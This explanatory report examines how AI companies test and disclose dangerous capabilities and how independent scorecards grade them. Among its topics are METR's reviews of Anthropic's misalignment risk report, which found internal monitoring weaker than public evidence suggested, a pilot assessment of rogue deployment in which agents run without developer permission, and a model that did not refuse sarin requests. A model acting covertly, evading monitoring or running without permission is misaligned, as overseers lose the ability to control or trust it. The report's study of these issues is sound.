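The cyber example is Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which apparently solved four of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set, according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the post in which Stein-Perlman launched the companion site. This was enough to pass the company's early-warning level. The company said the model still struggled with most of the hard challenges and had not reached the critical level, but it did not say where that level was or how well a human expert would do on the challenges.

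There were also signs of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind did not allow the model to use the internet, for security reasons, and mentioned no other tools. It also did not report how many attempts the model got, though Stein-Perlman had heard it was at least ten. He expected better tools to raise the score considerably. In the June post he was less critical, writing that the reported results were low enough to suggest the model was not dangerous. His remaining complaint was that Google DeepMind had not disclosed its thresholds.

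He found similar gaps in four other sets of tests:

| Tests | Result | Company's conclusion | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, biology (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | The model cannot consistently help users through the hardest steps | Human scores; details of the open-ended testing behind the conclusion |
| Anthropic, biology (Claude Sonnet 4) | Various scores, many with thresholds | The model does not need stronger protections | What most of the thresholds mean and which tests decided the matter |
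| OpenAI, cyber (Deep Research) | 70% on professional-level hacking challenges | The model does not succeed often enough to be dangerous | What success rate would be dangerous |
| Anthropic, cyber (Claude Opus 4) | Two of four network challenges solved; better than its predecessor on three simulated networks | The model does not have dangerous capabilities | The actual results on the simulated networks, two of which the predecessor had already passed |

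He also complained that Anthropic had quietly changed how it treated one biology test. The company said for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the test had become too easy and could no longer rule out danger, but it left out that warning for Claude 4 and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

The AI research group Epoch AI examined the same kind of evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI warned that models quickly reach top scores on such tests and that the implications for real-world risk are uncertain. It nonetheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. That is consistent with Stein-Perlman's criticism, since evidence too unclear to justify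 calling a model safe can still justify caution.

### How much did weak elicitation matter?

In Stein-Perlman's most dramatic example, Meta found in 2024 that language models scored poorly on its cybersecurity tests and concluded that they were unlikely to change hacking much for the time being. Other researchers reran the tests but let the models use tools and reason step by step, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the models were dangerous, but he argued that Meta could not have known this from its own results. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

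The evidence about Anthropic is harder to interpret. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had previously reported 0.51 for the older version. If the scores are comparable, METR's setup raised the older model's score by 0.30, about ten times the gain from using the newer model. But Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because the infrastructure differed, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged in the launch post that he had not looked closely into how METR reported its results.

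Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, counting a single attempt. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Stein-Perlman preferred the second method because people who use a model can often try again or choose the best of several answers. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts, but by 2025 it was reporting single attempts on such tasks.

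Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples because companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples show that weak elicitation can ruin a test, but they don't support his broader claim that reported capabilities are generally substantially lower than true capabilities.

### Replies and objections

No one spoke for the companies in the comments on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, but other readers objected. One called the argument somewhat circular and asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman mainly asked companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds. The objection would be a serious problem if he had wanted to impose his own threshold instead.

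Another reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests at the time did not require a long memory or learning on the job, so a model could do very well on them and still be of little use for a long, difficult project. That is a reasonable defense of high thresholds in general. But the reader could not see why Anthropic then considered only one of its two Claude 4 models potentially dangerous, and agreed that the company's lack of transparency was a problem.

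A third reader, Nick Laing, doubted that companies had any reason to report bad news about themselves. He expected them to use the reports mainly to show the public and shareholders that they were thinking about safety. He added that outsiders can check some of the findings once a model is public, which limits how much a company can misrepresent.

In a comment under the post, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. He was probably too pessimistic. Anthropic had already strengthened its protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities, and OpenAI took a similar step the following month.

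### Did later reports fix the problem?

OpenAI changed its position when it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, treating the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which requires stronger safeguards under its safety framework. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

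In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman thought this was the right call, but noted that the system did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests. He wrote that o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why it considered o3 safe. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that ChatGPT Agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI may therefore have had a reason to treat the two differently, but readers still could not tell what score would have changed its decision.

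By late August, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were also saying that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. A company that says this has to show that its safeguards work, rather than that its model is harmless. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters for dangerous answers were robust, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI claimed that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman wrote that the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He was less convinced by the companies' claims about protecting model weights from theft.

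Some later reports include the comparisons with people that he had found missing. *Five Things* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better than three-quarters of a group of 57 specialists on biology design tasks. Other researchers have also written a standard for reporting such tests, the one used in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

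Explaining the conclusion remains harder. A 2026 post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examined Anthropic's claim that this model could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. This threshold was higher than the one at issue in 2025, because Anthropic already assumed that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that it depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

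The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation, meaning that the tests did not bring out the model's full ability. In an RNA design task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model more computing time or publishing how its score changed as the token limit rose. Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons, though it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to review for other risks.

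METR had already checked an argument about automated AI research from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the Opus 4.7 that the Future of Life Institute graded. METR had no complaints about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A company can present its evidence well and still leave a gap in its reasoning, which is difficult to capture in a score for disclosure.

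### The end of the project

Stein-Perlman stopped updating both of his sites in September 2025. On his profile page, he lists AI Lab Watch as past work and says he is researching donation opportunities. When he launched the project in 2024, he looked for an institution to take it on, but it was still his own when the updates stopped.

Working alone let him publish a detailed criticism of ChatGPT Agent about a week after its release, while the Future of Life Institute needs months to collect evidence and consult its panel. But he had no one to take over when he moved on, and the scorecard quickly became outdated. It covers none of the models released in 2026, and its 1% for xAI's risk assessment was given before xAI published the tests that the Future of Life Institute later graded. His record of companies' safety research has lasted longer because the institute's staff built on it for their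 own index.

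## Do the scorecards agree with one another, and how precise are their scores?

Among the five companies that all four scorecards cover, Anthropic comes first and xAI last every time. The scorecards put OpenAI, Google and Meta in three different orders. Each cell in this table gives a company's rank among the five, followed by its score.

| Company | Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI's ratings (revised March 2026) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) |
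|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (46) | 1 (2.66) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 3 (35) | 2 (2.28) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) |
| Google | 2 (41) | 3 (2.01) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) |
| Meta | 4 (31) | 4 (1.32) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) |
| xAI | 5 (14) | 5 (0.65) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) |

The dates span a year, and all five companies released new flagship models in that time.

### How strong is the agreement?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. To calculate it, take the difference d between a company's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares for all n companies:

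ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The Stanford index and SaferAI have a rank correlation of 0.7 across five companies. Spearman's formula uses the squared difference between each company's two ranks. Anthropic and xAI have the same rank in both scorecards, so they add 0. Google is second in one and fourth in the other, which adds 4. OpenAI and Meta each differ by one place and add 1 each. The sum is 6, and with five companies the formula gives 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

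The next table gives the result for each pair of scorecards. Five of the six pairs share at least one more company, so the last column repeats the calculation with all the companies each pair shares.

| Pair | Five companies | All shared companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and AI Lab Watch | 1.0 | 0.83 (six) |
| Stanford and AI Safety Index | 0.9 | 0.79 (eight) |
| Stanford and SaferAI | 0.7 | 0.54 (six) |
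| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 0.9 | 0.94 (six) |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 0.9 | 0.9 (the same five) |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 0.7 | 0.81 (six) |

The average rank correlation for the five companies is 0.85, which is weak evidence that the scorecards agree, because five companies can be ordered in only 120 ways. Two random orderings would have a correlation of 0.7 or more in 14 of the 120 cases, or about 12% of the time, and 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

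Most of the agreement also comes from the companies at the two ends of the list, Anthropic and xAI. The average correlation for the other three is 0.25.

The correlations also depend on which edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard is used. In December 2025, the month of the latest Stanford index, the institute scored xAI (1.17) above Meta (1.10). Using that edition lowers the correlation with the Stanford index from 0.9 to 0.8, and the correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7.

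Some of the middle ranks depend on very small gaps. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point in SaferAI's ratings. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 50% instead of 10% for external audits, a criterion worth 2.5% of the total, Meta would have no lead. If those two companies swapped places, SaferAI's ranking would match the AI Safety Index's.

In the Stanford index, six points separate Google from OpenAI and four separate OpenAI from Meta. The two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. They settled those disagreements, and companies could correct mistakes, so the final error is probably smaller than that. But a few close judgments could still account for a four-point gap.

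AI Lab Watch has wider gaps, though its category scores changed in its last months. Stein-Perlman raised the risk assessment scores of Meta and xAI from 1% to 6% before he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

### Do they agree about testing?

The overall scores cover many subjects besides testing, so this table includes only the parts about evaluations and reporting. The SaferAI and AI Lab Watch figures are weighted subtotals of their published scores.

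| Company | Stanford evaluation indicators met (of 9) | AI Safety Index, Risk Assessment | SaferAI, testing and reporting | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | C+ | 40% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 4 | C+ | 30% | 32% |
| Google | 1 | C+ | 16% | 25% |
| Meta | 1 | D+ | 13% | 1% |
| xAI | 1 | D- | 8% | 7% |

The scorecards' disagreements about Google do not appear in this comparison, where no column puts Google ahead of OpenAI or Meta ahead of Google. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have a C+ in the AI Safety Index, but the Future of Life Institute says Google DeepMind's model cards are slightly less detailed than those of the other two.

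Google ranks above OpenAI overall in the Stanford index only because of the 91 indicators that don't concern evaluations, on which Google scored 40 and OpenAI 31. In AI Lab Watch, Google's lead over OpenAI came mostly from its support for safety research. Someone who wants to know which companies test and report best should therefore use the evaluation sections of the scorecards instead of the totals, although Stanford's evaluation scores are too coarse to separate Google, Meta and xAI.

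### Why do the overall rankings differ?

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, mainly using data from 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99.

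The study separates three reasons for disagreement:

- Scope: one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: two agencies judge the same thing by different evidence. One might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- Weight: two agencies give the same thing different importance in the total.

To measure each source of disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and gave every company a score from each agency in each category. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores, and reproduced the original ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. From these estimates, they attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. The results were similar with another set of categories and with data from 2017.

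Nobody could repeat this calculation for the AI scorecards with five companies, but the three categories still help explain particular cases.

Google and Meta rank differently in SaferAI's ratings and the Stanford index mainly because the two scorecards cover different subjects. SaferAI grades only a company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to model how harm could occur and to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary." Those commitments add very little to Meta's score in the Stanford index, where only one of the 100 indicators covers risk thresholds and most of the others cover subjects that SaferAI doesn't grade.

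The Stanford index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also disagree about DeepSeek. Among the eight companies that both indexes cover, DeepSeek ranks fourth by Stanford's scores and seventh by the Institute's. It discloses a moderate amount about how it built its model, which earns it points in the Stanford index, but it has published no dangerous-capability evaluations and no safety framework.

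None of the other three projects grades IBM, so its 95 points at Stanford don't contradict any grade elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute selects companies mainly for having the most capable models, and IBM's are small. The other projects also don't grade Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third at Stanford. Anthropic is fourth in the full Stanford list and first in the other three scorecards, but only because those three don't grade the companies above it.

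Two scorecards also clearly disagree on safety frameworks, where their scope is nearly the same. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI, whose indicators and evidence the panel used, scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind. The panel saw newer versions of some frameworks, which could explain the difference. Its reviewers may also have judged the same passages differently or given them different weights. Because the reviewers choose their own weights and don't publish them, readers can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the judgments.

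The choice of weights can change the order of companies whose scores are this close. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta only on risk treatment, by seven points. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other three dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.6% to 21.0%. In AI Lab Watch, equal weights would keep Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the same order, but Meta would tie with xAI instead of leading it.

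Scope probably explains a larger share of the disagreement here than among ESG ratings, because these four projects openly set out to grade different things, while the ESG agencies claim to measure roughly the same thing. The exact share would depend on how the indicators were grouped. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had compared only identical indicators, all the disagreement in their data would have counted as scope.

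They also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category. The same could happen when one reviewer grades Anthropic in several domains of the AI Safety Index. Anthropic leads five of the six domains. That may simply reflect better work, but outsiders can't test for a rater effect without each reviewer's grades.

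### Four scorecards are not four independent checks

Agreement is more convincing when graders work separately and from different evidence, but these projects borrow from one another. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's material and makes up a sixth of the overall score. For the Existential Safety domain, the institute started with AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, then added later work and more companies. The Current Harms domain includes two benchmarks from Stanford's CRFM, which also publishes the transparency index, though the benchmarks test how models behave rather than what companies disclose. SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch as evidence that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

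This borrowing doesn't seem to determine the order of the five companies. Without the Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety domains, the AI Safety Index's published letter grades still give the same order, though OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind becomes too small to be sure of.

The larger problem is that all four projects depend on what the companies write. Suppose Alder's system card says that its testers used a version of the model without refusal training, but the engineers had removed only part of that training. All four graders could give Alder credit. Their agreement would show that they had read the card correctly, but the claim would still be false.

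The graders' reliance on the same documents may also help explain why Anthropic always comes first. Anthropic publishes a great deal, which gives every grader more to reward. SaferAI rated only frameworks, partly to reduce this advantage, and in its ratings Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point.

### How a loss of 0.03 points cost OpenAI a grade

When the Future of Life Institute turns a company's average score back into a letter, it appears to round down, so a company gets a C+ only if its average reaches 2.3 and a B- only if it reaches 2.7. The Institute calls the number for each letter a "grade boundary", and all 17 overall scores in the tables of the last two editions fit this rule.

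The domain grades also suggest that scores are rounded down to the nearest letter. Anthropic's six domain grades in July 2026 average 2.55 when converted back to numbers, but its published overall score is 2.66. The published score is higher than the average of the letters for every company in both editions, as expected if the letters are rounded down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* also reports an average of 2.54 for OpenAI in Risk Assessment, which is closer to a B- than to the C+ OpenAI received.

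The last column of this table shows the grade each company would have received in July if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Nearest letter in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ |
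| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – | F |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's fell by 0.11, but they kept their grades of C and D-. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore not evidence that its safety practices got worse.

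Rounding down is a legitimate rule, but it affects some of the headline findings. The institute reported that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If grades were rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. The institute's broader point, that weak safety practices are not limited to one region, would still hold because xAI and DeepSeek have very low scores under either rule.

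The fall in the Risk Assessment grades is far too large for rounding to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a B in December, which requires an average of at least 3.0. In July OpenAI led the domain with 2.54, so Anthropic scored no higher, and each company lost at least 0.46 points. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both got a C+ in July, which requires at least 2.3, so each was at most 0.24 points behind OpenAI.

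### How much did the reviewers disagree?

Without the individual grades, readers can't tell whether a C+ means that the reviewers all thought a company was mediocre or that they were sharply divided. If five reviewers all give a C+, the average is 2.3. If they give an A-, a B-, a C+, a C- and a D+, the average is 2.34, and the company still gets a C+.

The reviewers' published comments show at least some disagreement. In Governance and Accountability, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

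A few small changes in reviewers' opinions would move a company across a grade boundary. If five reviewers grade each domain, one reviewer raising one grade by one step adds just over 0.01 to the company's overall score on average. About two such changes would have restored OpenAI's C+, and one could have tied Alibaba Cloud with Z.ai.

The panel also changed between editions. Two of the Future of Life Institute's eight December reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were not on the July panel, and Robert Trager joined it. If the two who left were more generous than Trager, scores could have fallen without any change at the companies. The institute could check this by comparing the six returning reviewers' average scores across the two editions, and it could publish the result without revealing any individual's grades.

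Comparing companies within a domain is safer than comparing domains. A harsh reviewer lowers the grades of every company in a domain, which leaves their order mostly intact. But not every reviewer grades every domain, so one domain could look worse than another partly because it had harsher reviewers.

### Mistakes in the Summer 2026 report

The report's summary table gives OpenAI a C for its score of 2.28, but the same score is a C+ in the results section. The Future of Life Institute almost certainly intended the C, which fits the rounding rule and appears in both its two-page summary and Axios. An arrow in the table also marks a fall from December's C+. The mistake doesn't affect OpenAI's score or its second place.

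Elsewhere the report refers to "eight companies" but lists nine, probably because the sentence was left over from the previous edition. It also says that no company exceeded a C- in Existential Safety. That is true, but the highest grade was a D+, so the wording makes the best results sound slightly better than they were.

The grading note on the index's web page could cause more confusion because it lists only whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, although the published grades use pluses and minuses. If scores were rounded down to those letters in the same way, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would also fail, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all get a C.

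## Can a grader judge an evaluation's quality from published documents?

A careful reader can often recognize a weak evaluation from a system card alone. If a company gave its model a single attempt and no tools, or never explained what score would be concerning, the reader can discount the result. Confirming that an evaluation was good is much harder, because a badly run test can still be described well. If a system card doesn't mention a test, the grader has to guess why.

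### Three explanations for a blank

Suppose Alder's system card doesn't mention a human uplift trial. Alder may never have run one, or it may have run one and kept the results private. It may also have published the results in a document that the grader missed or chose not to count, such as a research paper or an earlier model's system card.

The likeliest explanation depends on how open Alder usually is. Say a grader starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that Alder ran a trial, and that Alder publishes 90% of the trials it runs. If the grader then finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that Alder ran one anyway:

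(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If Alder publishes only 30% of its trials, the chance that it ran the trial despite the blank is 41%. A blank is therefore strong evidence that an open company skipped the trial, but much weaker evidence that a secretive one did. Mistakes by the grader weaken this evidence further. If the grader overlooks one published trial in five, the 9% chance for the open company rises to 22%.

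Graders sometimes overlook information, as the Stanford team found when it checked its own searches against an AI agent's. The Future of Life Institute uses its survey to fill such gaps, but can't do so for companies that don't answer.

### Should a blank count as a failure?

The main argument for counting a blank as a failure is that it gives companies a reason to publish. If graders ignored blanks, a company could protect its score by withholding an alarming result. If graders treat every blank as a failure, a company with a decent result gains by publishing it. The companies that still don't publish then look worse on average, so the best of them have a reason to publish too, and so on. Economists call this process unraveling.

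If a grader doesn't penalize omissions, a company can score lower for being candid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses several embarrassing admissions in the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. A risk report is a company's argument about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run, and that unmonitored agents had had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A grader who marked Anthropic down for these admissions but ignored what other companies left out would reward those companies for saying less.

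But unraveling works only if publishing is easy and safe, and if outsiders know that there is something to publish. Tests for biological weapons can fail either condition. Treating a blank as a failure also assumes that unpublished work wasn't done. On the Future of Life Institute's scale for Risk Assessment, an F means "no credible assessment". DeepSeek's blank entries show that it published no such assessment, but it may have made one.

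This matters particularly for Chinese companies, which share some information with regulators but don't publish it. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that China's binding rules require companies to file their algorithms and carry out security assessments before release, with penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. It suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with the government through other channels. Chinese regulators could therefore have test reports that graders haven't seen.

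That report probably wouldn't fill the blanks in Risk Assessment, because the binding national rules don't explicitly cover frontier AI risks. A draft Shanghai standard lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but it specifically requires testing only for cyberattacks. Filings with regulators could reasonably explain missing results on subjects the rules cover, but not why DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have published nothing about biological weapons. Filing also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a sentence about which assessments it has filed.

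A fairer scorecard would keep the penalty but apply it to disclosure, and would separate a confirmed "no" from missing information. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing, whereas for DeepSeek a grader knows only that nobody found evidence of any. Both companies can fail on transparency, but a grader can draw a conclusion about testing practice only for Z.ai.

### The missing reviews of Claude

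The AI Safety Index lists independent review as "Not Mentioned" for Anthropic's flagship model, Claude Opus 4.7. But METR had published at least three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments before the index's evidence cutoff on June 3, 2026.

METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic revised its report several times in the process, and METR revised its review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

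METR's later work includes tests of two newer models and two reviews of the August risk report.

| Published | What METR did | Models | Before June 3 cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes |
| March 12, 2026 | Reviewed its argument about sabotage | Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| May 8, 2026 | Reviewed its argument about automated research | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Yes |
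| June 9, 2026 | Tested a model | Mythos 5 | No |
| September 1, 2026 | Tested a model and assessed company data | Mythos 5.1 | No |
| October 20, 2026 | Reviewed its argument about misalignment | Models it had by July 15 | No |
| November 5, 2026 | Reviewed its argument about automated research | Models it had by July 15 | No |

The institute's entry is defensible because the indicator is about the current flagship, and every review before the cutoff concerned an older model. But a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody outside Anthropic checks its risk assessments. The staff were also more flexible with Google DeepMind, filling in much of the evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro. For Anthropic, they could have written that they found no review of Opus 4.7 but that METR had reviewed two arguments about Opus 4.6.

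The same problem affects other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the AI agents they used internally for the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's permission. The independent-review row has no place for this kind of outside scrutiny. The assessment doesn't contradict the row's blank entries, because METR wasn't checking the companies' tests on a flagship model.

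A company with a fuller scorecard entry doesn't necessarily deserve a better grade. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A scorecard that gave a point just for having an independent review would reward Anthropic for this one, so the grader also has to read what the review found.

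### What METR learned from a private report

METR's October 2026 review offers a rare comparison between what a company tells the public and what it tells a reviewer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, posed little risk of causing a catastrophe.

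The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, without access to logs or internal systems, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after Anthropic's feedback, but kept all its conclusions.

The report covered models that Anthropic had by July 15, 2026. The most capable was Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and which was slightly better overall than Mythos 5. None of the four scorecards grades models that are used only internally. The Future of Life Institute limits its indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations to released models because companies disclose too little about unreleased ones.

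In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it was wrong about alignment. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

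A grader who records only that an outside reviewer agreed can easily miss this difference. A model that can't act covertly for long is fairly safe even if its goals are bad and the monitoring is poor. If its successor can act covertly for long, the same safeguards may no longer be enough. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So even if the low estimate is right, that doesn't show that the process behind it works.

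The most important finding for graders is that METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of what Claude does inside the company was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR came to this view from examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The public report has an appendix of about eight pages on the monitoring, including how Anthropic tests it and its limitations. A grader would naturally give Anthropic credit for this detail, and could still come away with too good an impression of the monitoring.

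Missing evidence can bias a grade in either direction, and a grader who sees only public documents can't tell which. People who object to grading from documents often worry that it underrates secretive companies, but in this case one of the most open companies had a safeguard that was worse than it looked.

This is only one case, and METR could not publish the examples, so readers have to trust its judgment of them. The reviewers also relied on what Anthropic had written, so they would probably have missed an error that was also in the internal report.

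### More access, and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic announced much broader access for METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided company hardware and workspace, and gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR had agreed to the October 20 review under the earlier terms, although the review came out after the announcement.

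METR had far more evidence for its next reviews. Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

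*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speedup, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

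The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out most of the doubt. No blacked-out passage marked the omission, so only someone who had read both versions could notice that the public one sounded more certain.

The November work also shows a drawback of this kind of access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The next table compares three pieces of METR's work from that autumn.

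| | September 1: Mythos 5.1 | October 20: misalignment | November 5: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and METR's own tests | Internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive company data |
| Anthropic's control | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
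| Redactions | Not stated | None | Most of the best evidence on research speed |

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they can't know when a company omits something without saying so.

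Even with all the evidence, METR did not get a clear answer. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. With better access, graders no longer have to guess whether a company ran a test, but people can still disagree about what the result means.

Running separate tests doesn't fully solve this problem either. When METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks. It judged Mythos 5 to be a roughly normal step up from earlier models, based partly on a small amount of private evidence from Anthropic.

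### A closer look at single tests

Companies could give graders much of what they need by reporting their tests better, without granting private access. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a reporting standard called STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks. It divides the information that a company should publish about a test into six groups. Here is how Alder's report on its virus quiz would do.

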